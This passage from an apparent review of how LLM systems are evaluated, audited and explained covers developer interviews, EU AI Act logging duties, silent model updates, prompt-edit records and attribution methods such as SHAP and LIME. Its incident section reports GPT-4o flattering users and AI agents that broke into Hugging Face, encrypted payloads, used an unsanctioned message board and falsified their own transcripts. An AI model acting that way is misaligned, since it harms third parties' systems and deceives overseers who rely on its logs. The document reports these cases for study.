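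Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such judgement is a necessary adaptation to LLMs, and that teams should make it more systematic instead of waiting for better metrics. This is convincing for story dialogue, which has no correct version. Participants also needed to check whether the system had referenced the right file, and there the argument is less convincing because a program can do that check.

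### Scores that do not point to a cause

Participants reported five kinds of challenge, four of them known from earlier studies. Of the 19 participants, 10 had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what an evaluation was for, 13 had trouble defining a good output, 13 had trouble choosing a method, and 10 met technical or practical barriers, such as unstable services and the cost of expert reviewers. The fifth challenge, which 17 reported, is that teams collect evaluation results but cannot turn them into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

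Some results are too vague to act on. A young Black woman who tried a training-support chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted the complaint but could not tell from it whether to change the prompt's tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

Other results are exact but have many possible causes. One participant asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another complained that nobody can use a score of 4.6 out of ten to improve a product without knowing what produced the score. A third explained that the fault might lie in a combination of six things, including the components that choose which documents the LLM sees, so the team had to build separate tests to find it.

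The lender's agent would raise the same difficulty. If it decides a fifth of the test applications wrongly, it may have retrieved last year's policy, the prompt may be ambiguous about income, or the model may have ignored a clear instruction. The score would be the same in each case. Some measures would miss the first fault. Groundedness measures whether the retrieved documents support an answer, so an agent that correctly applied last year's policy would score well. One participant's team chose groundedness because it was the measure colleagues "were rejecting the least". When this participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was that it would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would stop the product.

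Teams that cannot find the cause of a problem sometimes start over, while others release the product anyway. One participant said that when an evaluation found problems late, colleagues released the product and promised to deal with the problems afterwards, but never did.

Part of the gap that Van der Maden and colleagues present as a new finding is older. The data scientist who could not tell "which side has the problem" had the same difficulty in 2020 with a model and the software around it. LLM products seem to make it worse because they have more parts that a team can adjust, and the team usually cannot inspect the most important one.

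The researchers draw three strategies from teams that coped better and from related work. The first is to plan the evaluation together with the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how they will detect it and what they can adjust. One participant, using a method from safety engineering, listed the outcomes to avoid, turned them into requirements and tied every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed where to intervene. The second strategy is to keep a shared log of impressions and changes, and to ask experts to explain why an output fails, not only to mark it wrong. One team reported that these records had saved weeks. The third is to change one thing at a time, record the effect, and then keep or reverse the change.

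Nobody has tested these strategies against an alternative. The evidence for changing one thing at a time is especially weak, since the example given is a team that often threw everything out and started over. Changing one thing at a time can also mislead when there are two faults. If the prompt is ambiguous and the retrieved policy is out of date, and either fault alone produces a wrong answer, fixing only one doesn't change the score. A team that keeps only the changes that help would then undo a correct fix.

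### The numbers from Microsoft

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) measured how common such complaints are at Microsoft. They interviewed 26 people on its product teams, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees, including anyone who had contributed to a code repository containing LLM code. They received 332 responses, 182 of which concerned LLM features.

In that group, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, 65.6% found evaluations by another LLM unreliable, and 52.0% said that complex prompts involved too many variables to test with confidence. Fewer reported that their teams chose metrics ad hoc (46.5%) or that the definition of a bug was unclear (29.6%). The 76.6% is the share of respondents who reported manual effort, though Van der Maden and colleagues cite it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.

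Nahar and colleagues also list 19 remedies that teams were trying. Of the respondents, 57% had worked out their own metrics with colleagues and experts, and 50.6% had used an LLM as a grader. Only 3.3% had tried LLM graders and found them useless, although 65.6% called such evaluations unreliable. The interviews suggest that this is because teams let the LLM make a first pass and then had people check its verdicts. The researchers concede that they did not measure how well any remedy works.

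The results-actionability gap also appears in Microsoft's interviews, which predate the term. An engineer whose team had no data scientist said, "We don't know what's going on and we don't know how to remedy this."

### Fifty questions about a prompt

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, interviewed 16 developers and listed what developers need to know when they change a prompt inside a program. They then refined the list by watching eight graduate students change prompts in their own projects, for 47 minutes on average, and checked it in a survey of 50 people, including those eight. The final list has 25 tasks and 50 questions, such as whether a change has made something worse.

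They next compared the list with the features of 72 research and commercial tools and found that no tool helped with 16 of the questions. Four of these were among the questions that developers rated most frequent or most worth answering:

- Which other parts of the prompt relate to the part I'm changing? (92% of those who rated it faced it often.)
- Where in the program's code does this part of the prompt depend on something? (91% faced it often.)
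- How representative are my test examples? (90% faced it often.)
- Which part of my change might have caused this behaviour? (67% faced it often, and 90% wanted help with it.)

Developers rated a question only if they had already rated its task as frequent or worth supporting. Only 45% called checking a prompt's dependencies frequent, so the 91% does not refer to all 50 respondents.

Three tasks had no support from any tool: finding a fault by comparing two versions of a prompt, finding a fault that lies outside the prompt, and recalling the reason for a change. In the observed sessions, one student's game-playing agent misbehaved because the surrounding code fed it hidden levels of the game, and another student spent over 55 minutes studying the code that assembled a coding agent's prompt. Only two participants in the interviews and sessions could recall or look up the reasons for changes,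 one from memory and the other from a spreadsheet. MYCIN's maintainers had the same trouble with rules whose purpose nobody had written down.

The count of 16 unsupported questions could be too high or too low. It may be too high because Liang and colleagues could have missed a tool that answers one of the questions, although they added the OpenAI and Anthropic developer platforms in October 2026. It may be too low because they counted a question as supported if a general-purpose feature might help with it indirectly, and participants still did some of the work by hand for all 34 supported questions.

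### Was it the code or the model?

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examines how undergraduates tested LLM applications they had built in 21 team projects, using 99 individual reports by the students. Students most often used exploratory testing, varying the prompts and inputs with some goal in mind. Unplanned tinkering was the second most common method, and fewer teams wrote automated tests. When the output looked wrong, teams often checked their own code first to rule out ordinary bugs. Some wrote tests that checked an answer's format but let its content vary, or made the program retry when the format was wrong.

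The paper divides the faults into problems in the code and problems in the model's behaviour, but its examples show how hard they are to separate. Under syntax errors in code, it quotes a student whose LLM sometimes returned answers in the wrong format. Under sensitivity to the prompt, it quotes one whose LLM suggested the same outfit whatever the prompt said, which is closer to insensitivity. ChatGPT first sorted the faults and two researchers checked the results, using only the students' descriptions.

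### Which complaints are new

Developers' complaints about transparency have changed the most. Before LLMs, engineers mainly distrusted explanations of a model's decisions. Developers who write prompts seldom rely on such explanations. Only 24% of the respondents surveyed by Liang and colleagues often debugged by asking the model to explain itself, the lowest figure for any task. They first struggle to decide whether an output is wrong. A lender can check a credit model's estimates against who repaid, but has no such record for checking a letter the model writes to a refused applicant. A participant in the Microsoft study said the hardest thing was answering "What is a bug?" This problem predates ChatGPT. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues in which builders of text-generating systems confused what they wanted with the metrics they used.

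Developers still complain about traceability, and some of their complaints have become more serious. In Mozilla's survey, 86% of the 22 people who answered said they knew where their training and test data came from. Developers who rent a model can seldom say the same about the data used to train and test it. Privacy rules also lead to what Nahar and colleagues call "no-eyes debugging", in which engineers have to repair a feature without seeing what customers typed or what the model replied. Ordinary software has this problem too, but a crash log at least records that something failed, while a badly worded answer leaves no such record. Agents make faults harder to notice because they carry on after a mistake. *XAgen* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at one multinational company, one of whom said that when nothing had gone right, "the agents are very good at just going through".

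Controllability was already a concern in 2020, when practitioners told Hong and colleagues that comparing a new version of a model with the old one was essential and poorly supported. It is still a concern, as 87% of the developers who rated the question wanted help finding out whether a prompt change had unexpectedly made something worse. Having to replace the model underneath a finished product is a newer problem. At Microsoft, 40.4% of respondents reported trouble with such migrations, and one manager described the effect of entanglement, saying that after a change of model or prompt "you have to go through everything again". An engineer there described rerunning the offline tests, attacking the system to find weaknesses, and getting a safety board's approval each time the model changed.

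### How far the answers reach

Interviews are good evidence that a difficulty exists and of how developers understand it, but weaker evidence about its causes. Some participants could not tell whether the prompt, retrieval or model was at fault, so the 17 reports of a results-actionability gap don't show which component usually fails.

What people say may also differ from what they do. Mozilla's respondents distrusted explanation tools, but data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied tended to over-trust them. Magalhaes's students wrote their reports for a final evaluation, so they had a reason to describe their testing as thorough. Liang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by watching people work, but they watched only eight people, all graduate students.

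The samples are also small and mostly self-selected. If all 182 Microsoft respondents rated manual effort, 76.6% is about 140 people, or 1% of those who received the email. Many recipients may not have worked on LLM features, and people with difficulties may have been keener to answer. Interviews conducted by toolmakers have a further bias, because they help the toolmakers decide or justify what to build. *XAgen* presents a debugging tool for agents, and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which concerns improving prompts and test sets together, draws on hour-long interviews in Korean with five practitioners. Several of the LLM studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may have reduced some of the problems developers reported, such as answers in the wrong format.

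Most importantly, none of these studies compares developers of learned systems with developers of rule-based ones. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which LaToza and Myers collected 94 hard-to-answer questions from 179 developers of ordinary software. A list of 50 questions about prompts therefore does not show that prompts are harder to manage than code. Nahar and colleagues also asked about non-LLM components for comparison, but did not report the answers in their paper.

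## Audits and incident reports: what the records of deployed systems contain

Interviews capture what developers remember and are willing to tell. Logs, version histories, release notes and published accounts of failures provide a partial check on interviews, because outsiders can read many of these records and compare them with a standard.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

One standard is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as a lender's system for scoring applicants. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how it runs. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that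 cover its accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system.

These articles roughly match traceability, transparency and controllability, but legislators wrote them more for users and overseers than for developers. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The lender's log could record the time and result of every decision but omit the prompt and model version used to make it.

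None of these duties binds the lender yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The date for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws is 2 August 2028.

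Systems already in service on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that starts using its agent in November 2027 therefore needs to know whether a rewritten prompt or a replacement model counts as a significant change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that AI rules rarely tie such terms to a clear threshold in behaviour. The European Commission has published an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training and does not address many changes to prompts, filters or retrieval.

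### Version labels and content hashes

To trace a refusal, the lender has to know which model version, prompts, tools, retrieval and runtime settings produced it. A version label such as "loan agent 7" may not identify these, because somebody can edit the prompt without changing the label.

A content hash is a value that a program computes from a file's contents. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing 45% to 40% in the prompt gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so in practice two different files never share a hash. A program can cover a whole configuration by hashing each component and then hashing the list of results. If the lender logs that final hash with every decision, a developer can later recompute it from the archived files and check whether they match the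 configuration that was used.

A hash identifies a file without storing it, so the lender must keep the files too. Anyone who can rewrite both the files and the log can hide a change, and a lender that rents its model cannot hash weights it never receives. Some components differ for good reasons. For example, a test system and a live system connect to different databases. Azarang separates the components that must match from those that may vary, because otherwise every comparison would report a change.

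Azarang's August 2026 survey examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software, models or agents. For each platform, it graded four kinds of record as kept by default, available if the customer turns on a feature, or absent. The counts below are for records kept by default.

| Record | Software delivery (20 platforms) | Models and agents (27 platforms) |
|---|---|---|
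| Hash of the deployed file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the release came from | 0 | 11 |
| Hash of the whole behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms give most or all of the configuration a fixed version number by default. That number is useful, but it is not always enough to recover the configuration that was running. On Google's Vertex AI, a numbered agent revision stores the addresses of some files instead of their contents, so a file can change while the revision stays the same. On Vercel, a team can change its routing rules so that a different model answers, without creating a new deployment. Dify lets its users delete old versions.

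Azarang describes a delivery pipeline that approved a release based on fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field. The records showed that a configuration had passed its tests, but not which one. The pipeline's own checks missed the problem, and an outside tool found it.

The zero in the last row deserves some trust, because a single counterexample would refute it and Azarang lists the pages behind every grade. But Azarang, an independent researcher working alone, used Anthropic's Claude both to grade the platforms and to repeat the grading blind. The two rounds agreed on 43 of the 47 grades in that row, though they may share mistakes because the same kind of model did both. The survey covers what vendors document, which may differ from what their platforms record, and it leaves out the hashes that some companies compute for themselves.

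Tools for hashing ordinary software are more mature, so Azarang could compare what projects promised with the evidence they published. Fifteen public GitHub projects had adopted tools that attach a verifiable statement of origin to each release. Only seven had published files on the release page that an outsider could check, and in five of those the evidence matched the promise.

### Models that change behind a fixed name

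A developer who rents a model also depends on the supplier's records. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that serve models from several makers. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour without matching public disclosure. The supplier may have altered the weights or introduced a new safety filter, system prompt or routing rule.

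The nine companies' scores for versioning, release notes and the link between safety tests and the model on sale ran from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of a possible 37. All nine offer model names with a date or version, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version. Two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to.

DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it put out ten documented releases under that name. If the lender's agent had called it, the agent's refusals could have changed even though its code and prompt stayed the same. DeepSeek did publish the changes. Eight of the nine companies keep public release notes, but fewer than half describe changes in the behaviour of existing models.

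Safety tests are also hard to connect to the model a customer is using. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request versions with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't match one to the other. Anthropic came closest to making this connection by naming the fixed version it tested. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report.

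Hosting services add further differences. Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own service does not. Only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can change the output. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, which Abraham and Bucknall take as proof that the method is practical. The method is technically practical, but customers cannot hash files on Replicate's servers, so they still have to trust the company to report the hash of what it runs.

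Testing the model from outside is an alternative, but six of the nine companies restrict it in their terms, either by barring benchmarking or by banning competitive use more broadly. The bans on competitive use may never affect a lender that tests its own agent.

One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The study measures disclosure and does not count silent updates, so a company's score does not show how often it changes its models quietly.

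### Prompt edits without reasons

Developers control their own prompts, so they could record every edit and the reason for it. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) checked how often developers do this. They collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 public GitHub projects, each with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity. GitHub stores each change as a commit, with a message in which the developer can describe it.

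Of 931 commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change. Most of these were vague, such as "Tweak prompts". Only 62, about 7% of all the messages, gave any specifics, and some of those described the edit without giving a reason. The repository still holds the old and new text, the date and the editor's account name, so a developer can trace a changed limit to a particular commit but often cannot learn whether the change was a mistake.

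Failing to record the reasons for prompt edits matters more when one edit can affect another. One developer changed an instruction to generate code in chunks of 150 lines but left a later instruction to generate the next 400. The researchers confirmed 15 such contradictions. They also tried to rerun prompts from 101 projects with documented changes to see whether the edits had worked, but found suitable test cases or sample inputs in only seven.

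The 21.9% may overstate the problem. The researchers used an LLM to pick out the relevant messages, and any it missed would lower the figure. About 60% of the commits added features, so their messages may have explained the feature without mentioning the prompt. There is no matching figure for ordinary code, whose commit messages can be just as terse. The data end in August 2024, although *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) still cites the finding.

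### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model's behaviour was a problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

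OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault and two more to undo it. It could undo the fault without knowing the cause because it had kept the earlier version.

OpenAI first attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback, an explanation that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". Its fuller account of 2 May describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to raise. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

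For example, if users start to object when a flattery score rises by 5 points, three changes that each raise it by 2 would pass when tested alone but together raise it by 6. If the changes also affect one another, the team would have to test every combination, each with its own training run. Three changes allow eight combinations, and ten allow 1,024. OpenAI's account mentions no such runs and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is plausible but unproven that the changes together caused the flattery.

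The records from before the launch were also misleading. Offline tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and decided to rely on the test results. The engineers in the interviews complained of scores that did not show the cause of a problem, but in this case the scores did not even show that there was one. OpenAI also conceded that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

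### Two faults in Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI stated on 15 May that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, getting around the company's review of prompt changes. It found the cause within two days, and promised to publish its prompts and to monitor the bot around the clock.

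On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI explained on 12 July that an update to other code, late on 7 July, had added outdated instructions to the model's input, where they stayed active for about 16 hours. To find the responsible lines, staff used ablation, removing parts of the instructions and rerunning the bot to see what changed. The lines they blamed included one that told the bot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and one that told it not to fear offending people who are politically correct.

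Instruction text is easier to investigate than training because staff can delete a sentence and rerun a prompt in minutes, while testing one component of the GPT-4o update requires training another model. Deleting lines one at a time can still mislead staff if two lines cause a fault only in combination, because removing either one stops the fault and makes that line look like the whole cause.

The July fault also shows that a published prompt file may not contain everything the model receives, because other code can add to the prompt. Both explanations rely on xAI's own account, since no outside investigator published a check of its logs.

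### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders checked more of the records in this case. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with an LLM that sorts security alerts, when several signals fitted together. It then used other LLM agents to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

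In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face took the actions from logs on a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that the agents had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them with the help of an open-weight model. The count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the quoted passage does not estimate how many it missed.

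Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July and its technical reconstruction on 27 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026), twelve days after the first recovered action. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

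Two staff members of the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 run transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unsanctioned message board.

These records were large but imperfect. METR's data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and METR had to reconstruct the timestamps and warns of small errors in them. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, because agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, although METR saw this only on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.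 Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent.

A run trace is the best evidence a developer has of what an agent did, but if the agent falsifies entries, a tool for reading traces cannot recover what it hid. The lender would need a second record that its agent cannot write to, such as the credit bureau's own log of queries. Hugging Face could compare the sandbox logs with its platform logs, which makes its reconstruction more credible than one based on transcripts alone.

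### Failures without a report

Incident reports cannot show how common such failures are. All four incidents were easy to notice, because millions of people use ChatGPT, Grok's replies were public, and the intrusion set off another company's alarms. If a lender's agent wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty, each applicant sees only their own letter, so the pattern of errors may go unreported.

Counting releases helps only a little. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It withdrew the April update, but it had no launch test for flattery, so its test results could not show whether an earlier update had made the model slightly more flattering.

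Published reports probably also make causes look easier to find than they are. A company that has not found an explanation cannot write as clear an account and has less reason to publish one. Companies may also prefer explanations such as an unauthorised edit or outdated code to ones that would call the whole product into question. METR's investigation reduces this problem, though OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could redact non-public information. METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

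Missing records are harder still to assess. A platform's documentation doesn't show how many customers turned on the optional logs, and a commit history omits prompt edits made directly on a live server. Even a complete log covers only what its designers chose to record. If the lender never logged which policy document its agent retrieved, a later audit can't establish whether last year's policy caused a refusal.

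## Tests of explanations against what the model computes

Logs do not record how a model balanced an applicant's income against existing debt, because that happens inside the weights. Explanation methods are meant to recover this from the model itself. Researchers can test these methods more strictly than interviews or audits allow. They change an input, scramble the weights or plant a fault, then compare the explanation with what they know to be true. Such tests measure faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computed.

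### Sharing the credit for a score

Feature attribution can divide the credit for an output among the model's inputs in several ways. The best known is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount the player adds by joining, over every order in which the team could form. For a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings.

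Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1 using income and existing debt. With neither input known, the score is 0.50, the average over all applicants. For one applicant, the score is 0.70 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known, and 0.80 with both.

- If income comes first, it adds 0.20 (from 0.50 to 0.70), and debt then adds 0.10 (from 0.70 to 0.80).
- If debt comes first, it takes away 0.10 (from 0.50 to 0.40), and income then adds 0.40 (from 0.40 to 0.80).

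Income's Shapley value is the average of 0.20 and 0.40, or 0.30. Debt's is the average of 0.10 and −0.10, or 0.00. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.80.

For n inputs, write v(S) for the score when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

summed over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Two inputs have only four sets to score, but 30 inputs have more than a billion, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

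A bar chart of these values would show a tall bar for income and nothing for debt, although debt changes the score whether it is added before or after income. The average does not show the interaction between them. Starting from 0.50, income alone adds 0.20 and debt alone subtracts 0.10, which would give 0.60 together, but the score with both is 0.80. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.20 equally, so income gets 0.20 + 0.10 and debt gets −0.10 + 0.10. A model that ignored debt, scoring 0.50 without income and 0.80 with it, would produce the same chart. The lender could safely delete the debt column from that model but not from the first.

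Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using Shapley values anyway and introduced SHAP, which many data scientists now use. They proved that only one additive division of the credit meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination of inputs. These conditions are reasonable for dividing credit fairly, but none of them guarantees that the model ignores an input whose share is zero.

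### How to leave an input out

The proof also assumes a definition of the score when an input is missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves this definition open and that the choice affects the result. A credit model, for example, cannot run with the debt field blank. One solution is to average the scores of applicants who have the same income. The other is to keep this applicant's income and fill in debts from random applicants. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both cause problems.

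The first method can give credit to an input that the model never uses, if that input helps to predict one it does use. This may help an auditor looking for a stand-in for race, but it misleads a developer looking for the column to fix. The shares also depend on how many columns carry the same information. Suppose the lender's file records one of the two inputs twice, once from the applicant and once from the credit bureau, and the two records always agree. The model's scores stay the same, but Kumar and colleagues' formulas give different shares.

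| Columns in the file | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt once each | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Debt recorded twice | 0.33 | −0.02 for each copy |
| Income recorded twice | 0.13 for each copy | 0.03 |

Debt seems slightly harmful in the second row and slightly helpful in the third, though the applicant and score are the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of one model could disagree for this reason.

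The second method creates applicants who could not exist. If the file holds monthly income, monthly repayments and the ratio between them, taking the ratio from another applicant might produce a person who earns €3,000 and repays €1,260 but has a ratio of 10% instead of 42%. The training data contained no such case, so the model's score for it is arbitrary, but the method still includes that score in the average. Slack and colleagues, whose work Kumar and colleagues describe, exploited this by building models that discriminate against real people but not against the artificial ones, so that the attributions look fair.

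SHAP's definition uses the first method, but its general-purpose estimator assumes that the inputs are independent, so in effect it uses the second. A developer who sees "SHAP value" on a chart may therefore not know which method produced it.

Even with independent inputs, the shares can be uninformative. If a model multiplies two inputs that each average zero, the values 10 and 0.1 give a score of 1, and each input gets a share of 0.5 although one is a hundred times larger than the other. The two shares are equal for any values, because the expected score is zero until both inputs are known.

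### LIME fits a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one that holds only near the case in question. LIME makes thousands of variations on the case by removing some of its parts, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It runs the model on each variation and gives more weight to those closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that uses only a few of the parts, and the coefficients are the explanation.

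Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. This fault was not apparent from the accuracy score, but the explanations made it possible to trace it to the training data.

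"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" also explains when LIME can fail. A straight line may not fit a model that curves sharply even close to the case, and the parts LIME uses may be unable to express the real reason. For example, if a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch of the image accounts for that. LIME can measure how well its line fits the variations, and a developer should check this before trusting the coefficients.

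The variations are random, so the explanation may change from one run to the next, as the data scientist in finance who called LIME "highly volatile" had noticed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty. The rule for weighting the variations is another choice. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual rule does not produce Shapley values, but that the same kind of regression produces them exactly with a different rule.

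### Credit does not show direction

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, but a positive income share, such as +0.30, does not mean that it would. Kumar and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that computes 2 − (x − 1)² from one input x, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 and the score at x = 1 is 2, so the input's share there is +2. But 2 is the highest score the model can give, so any change in x would lower it.

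Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the score and its average over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case in question.

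The proof works because completeness does not fix how a model behaves near the applicant. If two models use only income, score this applicant 0.80 and average 0.50 over all applicants, both give income a share of 0.30. Near this applicant, one model's score can rise with income while the other's falls, as long as each model's scores for distant applicants keep its average at 0.50, so the shares cannot distinguish the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the case and any share, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. The test's sensitivity and specificity can therefore add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

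The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the model class can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size can. It is a worst-case result, so attribution might still work well on the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attribution on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks and took 20 test cases for each dataset. To find the true effect of an input, they moved it through 20 values within a tenth of its range on either side and recorded the scores.

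SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at showing whether raising an input would raise the model's score, or whether the model responded to the input at all. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope of the score at the case being explained, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

They recommend querying the model repeatedly, which is also how they established the truth. The lender's developer can rerun the refused application with a monthly income of €3,100, €3,200 and so on, and see where the decision changes. This gives a direct answer in a few seconds. The developer has to choose which applicants and inputs to try, and an attribution chart may still be a reasonable source of guesses.

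*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly related. If income and savings were perfectly correlated, for example, retraining could shift weight from one to the other without any loss of accuracy. A ranking that was faithful to both the old and the new model would then reverse, so it wouldn't be stable. A ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the models, and one that left the two inputs unordered would be incomplete. If a developer sees the top reason for refusals change after routine retraining, the cause may be this effect rather than a fault.

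### Scrambled weights and planted faults

Attribution methods for images usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its examples because there is no pattern to learn.

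Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, and its combination with GradCAM failed, as their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The maps looked convincing because they traced the object in the photograph, and a simple edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produced similar pictures.

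These tests are a minimum standard. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for deep networks, responds to randomised weights. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still highlight the wrong pixels.

Tests that plant a known fault in a model are closer to a developer's work. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with all the birds against sky and all the dogs in bamboo forest. The network sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. The attribution methods correctly highlighted the background. The team then trained another network with a tenth of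 the labels wrong. For the mislabelled images, the attribution maps looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

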